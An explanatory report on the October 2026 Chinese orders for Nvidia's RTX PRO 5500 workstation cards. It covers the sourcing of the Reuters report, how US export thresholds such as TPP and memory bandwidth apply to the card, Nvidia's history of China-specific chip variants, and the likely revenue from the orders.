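# Reactions in Washington and markets to the October 2026 Chinese order for $35 billion of Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 cards

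## What Reuters reported and why it drew a response

In September 2026, the American chipmaker Nvidia unveiled the RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for professional computers. On October 20, the news agency Reuters reported that three of China's largest technology companies had ordered more than 3 million of these cards, with a combined sticker price of over $35 billion. The three were ByteDance, the company behind TikTok; Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider that also develops AI models; and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat.

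The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, out of concern that they would speed up Chinese AI development and help the Chinese military. The order got so much attention because Nvidia is barred from selling its strongest chips there, while the weaker RTX PRO 5500 complies with the rules, according to Reuters. The orders came to $35 billion, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the restrictions cut the company's share of China's market for AI data-center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Supporters of the controls worried that millions of these legal cards could do much of the work of the banned chips.

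### Cards, chips and what they do

A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a graphics processing unit (GPU) and its own memory. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which means doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels at once. AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic, so Nvidia, which started out serving video gamers, came to supply most of the AI industry.

Gamers buy consumer cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. Engineers, film studios and scientists buy workstation cards, which go into powerful desktop computers and usually have more memory. Nvidia's data-center chips, such as the H200 and the newer B300, go into large clusters, where fast links let thousands of chips work on one job.

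Those links matter most for training, the process of building an AI model. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of text and make small adjustments at each step to billions of numbers, the model's weights. The chips have to keep exchanging these adjustments, so slow links hold up the whole cluster. Slow links do less harm during inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, because a single request needs only enough chips to hold the model. Inference is often limited instead by memory, both how much of the model fits on a card and how fast the card can read it (its memory bandwidth).

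The RTX PRO 5500 looks reasonable for running language models. *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Bianews, lists Nvidia's preliminary specifications as 84 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second and a power draw of up to 600 watts. A language model reads its weights from memory for every fragment of a word it produces. The card can read its entire memory about 17 times a second (1,398 divided by 84), so a model that filled the card would write about 17 fragments a second for one user, which is fast enough for a chatbot. An operator can also serve many users from the same pass through memory, and many current models read only part of their weights each time.

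### Who decides what reaches China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls day to day. Under its rules, a company needs a license to send China a chip above certain technical thresholds, and BIS can refuse to grant one. The White House sets the overall policy and can tell BIS to tighten or loosen the controls. Congress gave the executive branch these powers and can change them by passing a law, often as an attachment to the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Its members can also hold hearings, demand documents and write letters.

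BIS has reviewed sales of the H200 to China case by case since January 2026, but Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) describes the RTX PRO 5500 as falling below the level that would trigger US restrictions. If that is right, nobody in Washington had to approve the October orders, and anyone there who objected to them would have to change the rules.

Sales also depend on Beijing, which has discouraged and sometimes blocked purchases of Nvidia chips, partly to help domestic suppliers such as Huawei. The first H200 shipments, for example, reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, after Beijing had loosened its block on imports. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (2026) adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

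### The card that few Chinese companies wanted

A year earlier, Nvidia had offered the same customers a similar product, the RTX 6000D, a workstation card cut down to meet US rules and also intended mainly for inference. *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (Liam Mo and Brenda Goh, Reuters, mid-September 2025) reported that demand was lukewarm and that some major firms had chosen not to order. Two people with knowledge of procurement talks told Reuters that buyers thought the card, at about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), was expensive for what it did. In tests of samples, it performed worse than the RTX 5090, which Washington had banned from China but grey-market traders still sold there for less than half the price of the RTX 6000D.

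Analysts had expected a very different outcome. JPMorgan forecast that Nvidia would produce about 1.5 million RTX 6000Ds in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley predicted 2 million in the pipeline.

Price was only part of the problem. The next day, Bloomberg reported in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had told companies that week to stop testing the card and cancel their existing orders. Before then, several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands. That is a tiny fraction of 1.5 million, so the account of weak demand holds up. But because the regulator stepped in the same week Nvidia began shipping the card, nobody can know how many the companies would have bought.

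Another reason for Chinese companies to wait in 2025 was the hope that Washington would soon allow sales of something better. Two of Reuters' sources said that hope had faded by the autumn of 2026, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). The restrictions were still in place and computing capacity was still scarce.

### A new card and a signal from Beijing

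Nvidia quietly introduced the RTX PRO 5500 on September 14, 2026. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, noted that it has 21,760 processing cores, the same number as the RTX 5090. It also uses the same underlying chip as the RTX 5090 but has 52 gigabytes more memory. It sits between the existing RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 workstation cards in Nvidia's range, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026). The hardware press covered it as a product for professionals.

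Less than two weeks later, on September 27, the technology news site The Information reported that Beijing had signaled it could let some domestic companies buy the card. The article, *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, cited two people familiar with the matter and described Chinese AI firms as struggling to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents.

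Reuters relayed the story the same day. Its article, *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), said the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had told some Chinese companies that the government intended to approve the purchases, but Reuters said it could not immediately verify this. AsiaOne's slightly later version, under the same title (2026), added that the ministry had recently asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to report how many cards they planned to buy.

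"Intends to approve" is stronger than "weighs", the word in the headlines, but neither amounts to a permit. Still, the reported position was a marked change from the instruction of September 2025, and it helps to explain why three companies would place very large orders within weeks. A company that has just told its ministry how many cards it wants has a reason to order them.

### The report of October 20

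Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) rests on three people, all of whom asked for anonymity because they had no authorization to speak to the media. They did not all vouch for everything. This is how the main claims divide:

| Claim | People behind it |
|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million cards | Two |
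| The price is about $11,400 per card | Two |
| All customers in China together have ordered more than 6 million | Two |
| Nvidia has said it cannot guarantee to fill the orders | Three |
| The buyers plan to use the cards mainly for inference | Three |
| Nvidia told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they requested | One |
| Nvidia can make no more than 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027 | One |

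According to Stan's summary of the report, Nvidia told customers to expect early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Two of the sources also expected that from 2027 Nvidia would give much of its manufacturing capacity to Rubin, its next platform for large data centers.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, declined to comment. Nvidia complained of "outdated" curbs. Two weeks later, when Bloomberg asked about the same orders, an Nvidia spokesperson blamed both old US controls and China's own limits on American imports, and declined to discuss shipment figures. The reply suggests that Beijing's restrictions had not ended by early November, despite what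 the ministry had signaled in September.

The central figures are consistent with each other. Three million cards at $11,400 come to $34.2 billion, so a total above $35 billion implies roughly 3.1 million cards or more. Bloomberg's report of November 4 put all Chinese orders at about 6 million cards and $70 billion, which matches the larger figure that two of Reuters' sources had given. However, Bloomberg also relied on unnamed people, who may have included some of Reuters' sources. The claims about what Nvidia can supply were initially weaker because each came from only one person.

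Reuters called the $35 billion a sticker price, but the card had no public price at the time. Bianews noted that Nvidia's product page still read "coming soon" on October 21. By November 12 the card had appeared at $17,999, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* (2026). Three million cards at that price would cost $54 billion. The Chinese companies may have negotiated a volume discount, or the price may have risen in the meantime.

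The order is too large to be meant for designers' workstations. Three million cards at full power would draw 1.8 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, not counting the computers around them or the cooling.

### Orders, sales and deliveries

An order becomes a sale when the seller supplies the goods and the buyer becomes liable to pay for them, and the RTX PRO 5500 cards will add nothing to China's computing power until they are delivered and installed. Deliveries could fall short if Nvidia can't make enough cards or if BIS changes its rules before the first large shipments in 2027. Beijing could also withhold or withdraw its approval, as happened when China's regulator told RTX 6000D buyers to cancel their orders.

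Shortages also inflate orders. If a supplier tells customers that each will get perhaps a tenth of what it orders, a customer that needs 100,000 cards has reason to order a million. No one has shown that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent did this, but they had the incentive, so the 3 million figure is a better guide to how anxious the companies were than to how many cards they could use.

Some of these distinctions disappeared as the story spread. Stan wrote on the day of the report that the three companies "are paying" about $11,400 per card. Two days later, Bianews opened its summary by saying that Nvidia itself had announced the limit of 3 million cards in 2027, which Reuters had attributed to one anonymous person. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* (2026) cited earlier reports that Chinese firms had "spent $35 billion", although the evidence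 so far shows only that they had asked to.

### Timeline, September to early December 2026

- September 14: Nvidia unveils the RTX PRO 5500.
- September 27: The Information reports that China's industry ministry has signaled it will let some companies buy the card.
- October 20: Reuters reports the orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.
- November 4: Bloomberg reports that Chinese orders total about 6 million cards, worth some $70 billion, and that buyers expect about 1% of them within four months.
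- November 9: Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia has set a 51% non-Chinese quota for overseas cloud partners. These companies rent out computing power over the internet, which gives Chinese firms a way to use chips that they cannot import.
- November 12: TechRadar reports a listed price of $17,999 for the card.
- Mid-November to early December: allegations about Jensen Huang set off a larger fight in Washington over chip exports.
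- December: Nvidia's early samples are due, with a first batch of several thousand cards expected by the end of the year.

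## How US export rules treat the RTX PRO 5500

Whether Nvidia can send the RTX PRO 5500 to China without a license depends mainly on how fast the card computes and how fast it reads its memory. Its memory speed is public and is just under the reported limit. Nvidia has not published its computing speed, but similar cards suggest that the chip at full speed would be well over the limit. If the card can be exported without a license, Nvidia has probably slowed it down on purpose. No named US official appears to have publicly confirmed that the card complies.

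### How BIS measures computing speed

BIS scores chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of these operations. BIS counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and Nvidia's recent ones do about twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference. If a chip still scores differently at different lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

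Nvidia's advertised speeds usually have to be halved before they go into the formula. Nvidia usually quotes "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, and assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Sparsity doubles the advertised speed, but BIS ignores it. The figure needs no adjustment for multiply-accumulates because it already counts each one as two operations.

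For example, Nvidia's datasheet lists the RTX PRO 5000, the next card down in its range, at 2,064 AI TOPS, a 4-bit figure with sparsity (NVIDIA, 2026). Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity gives 1,032, and multiplying by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 4,128.

BIS set the present thresholds in October 2023, when it rewrote the entry for AI chips on its control list in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under the main thresholds, according to a guide from the Japanese company Timewell, a chip needs a license for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (explained below) is at least 5.92.

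Nvidia can still sell a chip that requires a license if it obtains one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is how the H200 became eligible. For stronger chips, BIS still starts from a presumption of denial in most circumstances, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). An RTX PRO 5500 that failed the tests would therefore go through the same case-by-case review as the H200, and BIS could refuse, delay or attach conditions to each sale.

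### Chip size and the workstation label

A company could get around a limit on speed per chip by selling two small chips instead of one large one. To prevent this, BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same.

BIS also has a lower tier of controls for data-center chips with a density below 5.92. This tier covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2.

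The density tests apply only to chips that companies design or market for data centers. For gaming and workstation cards, only the 4,800 TPP threshold matters. The RTX PRO 5500 uses Nvidia's GB202 chip, which measures about 750 square millimeters. A data-center chip of that size would need a TPP below 2,400 to avoid the controls, while a workstation card only has to stay below 4,800.

Nvidia calls the RTX PRO 5500 a "Workstation Edition", and ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) describes it as a card for rack-mounted workstations, with air or liquid cooling. For the larger RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia offers a separate Server Edition, which it recommends for data-center work such as inference. That helps Nvidia's case that the 5500 is a workstation card, since the company can point to a different product for data centers.

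The buyers' plans suggest that the card is a data-center product, but the test concerns how Nvidia designs and markets it. BIS could reasonably ask whether Nvidia is still marketing a workstation card when it takes orders for millions of them from cloud providers. A TPP just under 4,800 would give the card a performance density of about 6.4, so Nvidia would need a license if BIS decided that it was a data-center product.

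The rules also make an exception for gaming and workstation cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The exporter can notify BIS 25 days before shipping such a card to China, and BIS can then let the shipment go ahead or require a license. Nvidia has generally preferred to make a slower card.

### The memory limit of April 2025

The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory while keeping its computing power under the limit. The chip's TPP was 2,368, just below the 2,400 line for data-center chips, but it could read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second. Timewell puts its computing speed at roughly 15% of that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, but notes that it can beat the H100 by more than 20% on some inference work, where memory matters more than computing speed.

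In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the H20, AMD's competing MI308 and "their equivalents" (Mathew, 2025, *US issues export licensing requirements for Nvidia, AMD chips to China*). Nvidia told investors in a filing that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Interconnect, or input/output, bandwidth is how much data a chip can exchange with other chips each second.

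The filing gave no limits in gigabytes per second, and BIS did not publish any. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks BIS probably used "is informed" letters, which privately notify a company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The firm's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes these letters as an increasingly common tool. Unlike the TPP thresholds, the contents of a letter to Nvidia would not be public.

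The best public account of the numbers came by way of another chipmaker. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a license for any chip that met one of these conditions:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- input/output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for the two together

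Nvidia may have received a letter with different wording. Still, the products it has designed for China since then fit these limits closely.

### Does the RTX PRO 5500 pass?

The RTX PRO 5500 falls just under the reported memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's product page lists its memory bandwidth as 1,398. The card connects to the rest of the computer through a standard PCIe 5.0 slot, which carries about 128 gigabytes per second counting both directions. The combined bandwidth is therefore about 1,526 gigabytes per second, comfortably under the combined limit of 1,700.

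The memory figure is unlikely to be a coincidence. Bandwidth depends on the width of the connection to the memory (the bus) and the speed of each wire. TechRadar counts 28 memory modules, split between the two sides of the board, which suggests a 448-bit bus. The card maker PNY lists 416 bits, but Lilly suspects a typo. If the memory ran as fast as it does on the RTX PRO 5000, the card would reach 1,568 gigabytes per second with the wider bus or 1,456 with the narrower one, both over 1,400.

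The RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second may simply reflect a narrower memory bus, not an effort to meet the export limit. The Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000 has a 512-bit bus and a bandwidth of 1,597 gigabytes per second, according to the datasheet from NVIDIA (2025). The same memory speed on a 448-bit bus would give seven-eighths of that, or 1,397. But Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia designed for China, also had a bandwidth of exactly 1,398, so Nvidia at least knew how that figure compared with the limit.

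Computing speed is a different story. Nvidia has not published an AI TOPS figure for the RTX PRO 5500, so nobody outside the company can calculate its TPP directly. It is possible to estimate what the chip could do at full speed by scaling from related cards according to their number of processing cores:

| Card used for the estimate | Cores | AI TOPS (4-bit, with sparsity) | TPP of that card | Implied TPP for the RTX PRO 5500's 21,760 cores |
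|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5000 | 14,080 | 2,064 | 4,128 | About 6,400 |
| RTX 5090 | 21,760 | 3,352 | 6,704 | About 6,700 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 24,064 | About 4,000 | About 8,000 | About 7,200 |

The estimates differ mainly because the cards run at different clock speeds, but all the estimates are far above the threshold of 4,800. To get under it, Nvidia would have to cut the chip's AI computing speed by a quarter to a third.

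Nvidia has limited the same chip's AI speed for China before. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card it made for China in January 2025, had all 21,760 cores of the RTX 5090, but Nvidia lowered its AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 TOPS. That gave it a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,750, about 1% below the export-control threshold. The RTX PRO 5500 may therefore have lower AI performance than the RTX 5090 even though it has the same cores.

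A cap would also explain a mismatch Lilly noticed in September between the card's name, which places it in the middle of Nvidia's workstation range, and its core count, which is near the top. A TPP of about 4,750 would put the card a little above the RTX PRO 5000 and well below the RTX PRO 6000, as its name suggests.

This is an inference. Nvidia might instead plan a slower version for China under the same name, or it might rely on the exception that requires notice to BIS. The reports that the card complies could also be wrong. Nvidia could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the card's 4-bit speed. If that speed is below 2,400 AI TOPS, the card passes the computing test as a workstation product.

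### How the card compares with Nvidia's other chips

The table compares the card with two chips that Nvidia adapted for China and two that it sells to the rest of the world. The TPP figures are calculated with the BIS formula, using speeds from Nvidia's specifications or, for the H20, from trade press reports. Link speeds include both directions.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips | Status for China |
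|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | Unpublished; must be under 4,800 to pass | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | PCIe, about 128 GB/s | Reported exportable without a license |
| RTX 6000D | Unpublished | About 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | PCIe, about 128 GB/s | Reported exportable; Beijing told companies to cancel orders in 2025 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | About 4,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s | License required since April 2025 |
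| H200 | About 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s | License required; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B300 | More than 50,000 | About 288 GB | About 8,000 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | License required; presumption of denial |

If Nvidia has capped the RTX PRO 5500 just under 4,800, the card computes about twice as fast as the H20 but reads its memory about a third as fast. Its links to other cards are about a seventh as fast as the H20's, which makes it much harder to use in large groups for training. The H200 is at least three times as fast as the RTX PRO 5500 at both computing and reading memory.

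The RTX 6000D's computing speed raises the same question. TechRadar lists 156 processing clusters for it and 170 for the RTX PRO 5500, and scaling by size again gives a full-speed TPP well above 4,800. If Nvidia slowed the RTX 6000D to keep it within the rules, slowing the RTX PRO 5500 a year later would have been routine.

### Why new chips keep landing just under the line

Under a fixed threshold, a chipmaker knows exactly how much performance it can sell without asking permission. Customers pay for performance, so the most profitable legal chip is usually the one just below the limit. Nvidia can take a chip it already produces and disable some cores, slow the memory or restrict certain calculations, which costs far less than designing a new one.

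The rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing speed with links of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. In response, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which kept most of the earlier chips' computing power but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

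A year later BIS dropped the condition about links and introduced the TPP and density tests, which covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then released the H20, with less computing power and very fast memory. The new tests also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia disabled about a tenth of its cores and sold the result in China as the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

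BIS closed the memory gap in April 2025. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The administration reversed the halt on H20 sales about three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025), but Nvidia still needed licenses. In the meantime, it turned to chips with GDDR7, the kind of memory used in gaming cards, and developed the RTX 6000D. GDDR7 is slower than the stacked memory in data-center chips.

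Gaming cards went through the same change. Washington blocked the RTX 5090D, according to Asia Times, and in August 2025 Nvidia started selling a further reduced version, the RTX 5090D V2, with less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. Some cards, such as the RTX 5080, with a TPP of about 3,600, need no adjustment. Asia Times reported that Chinese buyers could still get the RTX 5080.

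In each round, BIS restricted a feature that Nvidia had not reduced in its previous China model, and Nvidia then reduced it just enough to comply. The Congressional Research Service describes AMD calibrating chips in the same way, and cites a report that Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker, recalculated the features of its chips to fall below the 2022 controls. It also points out that BIS takes time to write rules, so companies can learn what is coming and Chinese buyers can stockpile.

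Nvidia has another reason to keep a legal product on sale in China. When Chinese regulators approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, they required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. In September 2025, they announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of that approval.

China can still block cards that meet the US limits. Chinese customs began blocking the RTX 5090D V2 on May 15, 2026, the day President Trump's delegation left Beijing after a summit. A columnist quoted by Asia Times wrote that many Chinese developers had been using the card for AI training and inference, and that the ban closed a back channel to Nvidia's Blackwell technology. Four months later, Nvidia introduced the RTX PRO 5500, which also uses Blackwell and has three and a half times as much memory as the RTX 5090D V2.

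### Rules about who buys the card and what for

A chip below every threshold can still need a license, depending on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a security risk, and exporters need a license to send them many US goods, including ordinary ones. Separate rules restrict sales to military users.

The rule on supercomputers could matter more for an order of this size. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 200 quadrillion standard 32-bit calculations per second (or 100 quadrillion at 64 bits) within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the size of a large server hall. One RTX PRO 5500 should do about 100 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, an estimate scaled from Nvidia's figures for the RTX PRO 5000 and 6000. At that speed, around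 2,000 cards would reach the threshold, or closer to 3,000 if Nvidia has lowered the clock speed. Even 3,000 cards would be only about a thousandth of the October order.

This argument has already had some success. Nvidia told investors in 2025 that the government's restriction on the H20 addressed the risk of the chip ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Shortly before, the Institute for Progress, which published *The H20 Problem*, had urged BIS to stop H20 shipments and argued that they broke the supercomputer rule. An editor's note later presented the government's notice as agreement with this claim. That goes a bit further than Nvidia's account, in which the government was concerned about a risk.

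How the rules apply to the RTX PRO 5500 would depend largely on what Nvidia knows. Companies have to watch for warning signs, but the Congressional Research Service observes that the "knowledge" standard limits their liability for the final use of their exports. Chinese companies could also spread the cards over many small sites, since inference doesn't require thousands of them in one room. But Nvidia would struggle to fill an order for a million cards without any idea of where they were going.

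These rules cover goods that cross a border. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and a November 2026 interim rule addresses that practice (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

### Has anyone official confirmed that the card is exempt?

The US government has apparently not said in public whether Nvidia can ship the RTX PRO 5500 to China without a license. When The Information and Reuters reported in September that Beijing might allow purchases, one account of the news noted that Washington had not confirmed this. On October 20, Reuters called the card export-compliant, and Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* described it as "fully compliant" with US restrictions, but neither cited a named official or a document from the Bureau of Industry and Security. In its complaint about "outdated" curbs, Nvidia did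 not say whether the card needs a license.

The silence is consistent with normal procedure, in which exporters classify their own products. Nvidia compares the card with the control list and ships it if it finds that no license is needed. A company that is unsure can ask BIS for a ruling, but BIS does not normally publish the answer. Even Congress has trouble getting access to these decisions, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers ensure that BIS gives them its classification rulings and licensing data.

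BIS probably knew about the card. In its table of Nvidia's modified chips, the Congressional Research Service cites reports from September 2025 that BIS was consulting with the company about a planned chip, the B30, and possibly about the RTX 6000D. After losing billions on the H20, Nvidia had good reason to check again before offering millions of a similar card. But consultation isn't approval, and nobody has reported what, if anything, officials told the company about the RTX PRO 5500.

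The public evidence indicates that Nvidia's customers and the press regard the card as exportable without a license, and that its published memory figures fit the reported limits. Its computing speed remains unknown. Even a private assurance from BIS might not last. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20, which it had sold legally for more than a year.

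## What the order was worth to Nvidia and how investors reacted

Nvidia will probably collect only a small part of the $35 billion. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners they might get 5% to 10% of what they requested. That would bring in about $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion, an amount Nvidia now takes in every one to three days.

Investors' reaction to the order is harder to establish. Chinese chip stocks fell in late September, when news emerged that Beijing might approve purchases of the card. But no established financial outlet appears to have linked a share-price move on October 20 or 21 to the order, and no named analyst appears to have published an estimate of how much it would add to Nvidia's sales.

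### From orders to revenue

The table shows the reported price of $11,400 multiplied by different numbers of cards, and how each total compares with Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, or about $1.27 billion a day, for the three months that ended on October 25, five days after the Reuters story.

| Orders filled | Cards | Revenue | Share of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue | Days of Nvidia's revenue |
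|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all Chinese orders | 60,000 | $0.7 billion | 0.6% | About half a day |
| 5% of the three companies' orders | 150,000 | $1.7 billion | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| 10% of the three companies' orders | 300,000 | $3.4 billion | 3% | 2.7 |
| All of the three companies' orders | 3 million | $34.2 billion | 30% | 27 |
| All Chinese orders | 6 million | $68.4 billion | 59% | 54 |

The three companies ordered slightly more than 3 million cards, so their orders total over $35 billion, and 10% of that is about $3.5 billion.

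The price matters much less here than the number of cards. Even if the Chinese companies paid $17,999 per card, the price at which it appeared in November, filling 5% to 10% of their orders would bring in $2.7 billion to $5.4 billion, less than a twentieth of one quarter's revenue.

Nearly all the revenue from the order would fall in Nvidia's fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), because commercial deliveries are due to start only in the first quarter of 2027. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that management raised its growth forecast for that year from 70% to roughly 75%.

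Nvidia's revenue for the second and third quarters of fiscal 2027, plus its forecast for the fourth, comes to $342 billion. If first-quarter revenue was only $57 billion, the same as in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the full year would total about $400 billion. Growth of 75% would then bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $700 billion. Filling all of the three companies' orders would supply about 5% of that, and filling a tenth of them would supply about 0.5%.

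The full order would add meaningfully to Nvidia's sales without transforming them, but the part Nvidia reportedly expects to fill would add very little.

### How many cards can Nvidia deliver?

Four estimates of supply have come out since September, and they appear to differ widely. The Information reported in September that Nvidia could supply 500,000 cards a quarter for China, but according to reports in November, Chinese buyers were getting about 1% of what they had ordered.

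The 1% figure originally came from Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware quoted Bloomberg on November 4 as saying that "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" would arrive over the next few months. Europa Press presented the figure as what Chinese AI labs expected to receive, so it is the buyers' forecast and may not be Nvidia's plan. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gave the delivery period as four months, ending in early 2027.

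| Source | Estimate | Period | Cards for China | Revenue at $11,400 a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, September | 500,000 cards a quarter for China | Each quarter | 500,000 | $5.7 billion |
| Reuters, October | 5% to 10% of quantities requested | Not given | 300,000 to 600,000, if it applies to all 6 million | $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion |
| Reuters, October | At most 3 million cards worldwide | 2027 | Not given | At most $34.2 billion worldwide |
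| Bloomberg, November | About 1% of 6 million cards | About four months | About 60,000 | $0.7 billion |

Much of the disagreement between Bloomberg's 1% and Reuters' 5% to 10% comes from the different periods they cover. The 1% covers the months in which Nvidia is only starting to ship. November and most of December would bring little beyond samples, so most of the 60,000 cards would have to arrive in January and February, at perhaps 30,000 a month. At that pace, Nvidia would deliver 360,000 cards in all of 2027, or 6% of the 6 million ordered, so both estimates could be right. Headlines saying that Nvidia "can only fulfill 1%" of the orders made a slow start sound like a permanent limit.

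The Information's figure is harder to reconcile with the 5% to 10%. At 500,000 cards a quarter, China would receive 2 million in a year, a third of the 6 million its companies have ordered. The 5% to 10% may describe a single quarter's allocation, in which case the two reports would agree, since 500,000 is about 8% of 6 million. Nvidia may instead have planned for 500,000 in September and cut the number as it committed more of its production to other chips, or it may have meant 500,000 as a rate to reach later in 2027. Nobody has reported which of these is true.

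The worldwide limit gives some reason to doubt that China will get as little as 5% to 10% over the whole year. If Chinese companies received at most 600,000 cards, customers elsewhere would have to buy 2.4 million for Nvidia to reach 3 million. At $11,400 each, those would cost about $27 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with US regulators, puts revenue from Edge Computing, all of Nvidia's business outside data centers, at $8.2 billion for the quarter, or about $33 billion a year. It is hard to believe that one workstation card would nearly double that revenue. Either Nvidia will make far fewer than 3 million cards, which the words "no more than" allow, or China will get more than a tenth of its orders.

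A sensible estimate for deliveries to China in 2027 is therefore about 300,000 to 2 million cards, worth $3.4 billion to $22.8 billion. The more recent reporting supports the low end. Even the high end would be only about 3% of the revenue that Nvidia's growth forecast implies for fiscal 2028.

The number of cards is also a better measure than the percentage of orders filled. If the shortage has inflated the orders, Nvidia could fill 10% of them and still meet more than 10% of real demand.

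### Competition with Rubin for manufacturing capacity

Two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin from 2027. Nvidia sells Rubin graphics processors with its own Vera central processors in a data-center system called Vera Rubin, which began shipping in the quarter that ended in October. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the system's revenue for that quarter at about $20 billion. That is more than half the value of the three companies' order, and it came from customers whose purchases neither Washington nor Beijing was likely to block. Kerravala adds that the biggest cloud companies got Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time they had needed for its predecessor, Grace Blackwell. Faster installation also lets customers order the next batch sooner.

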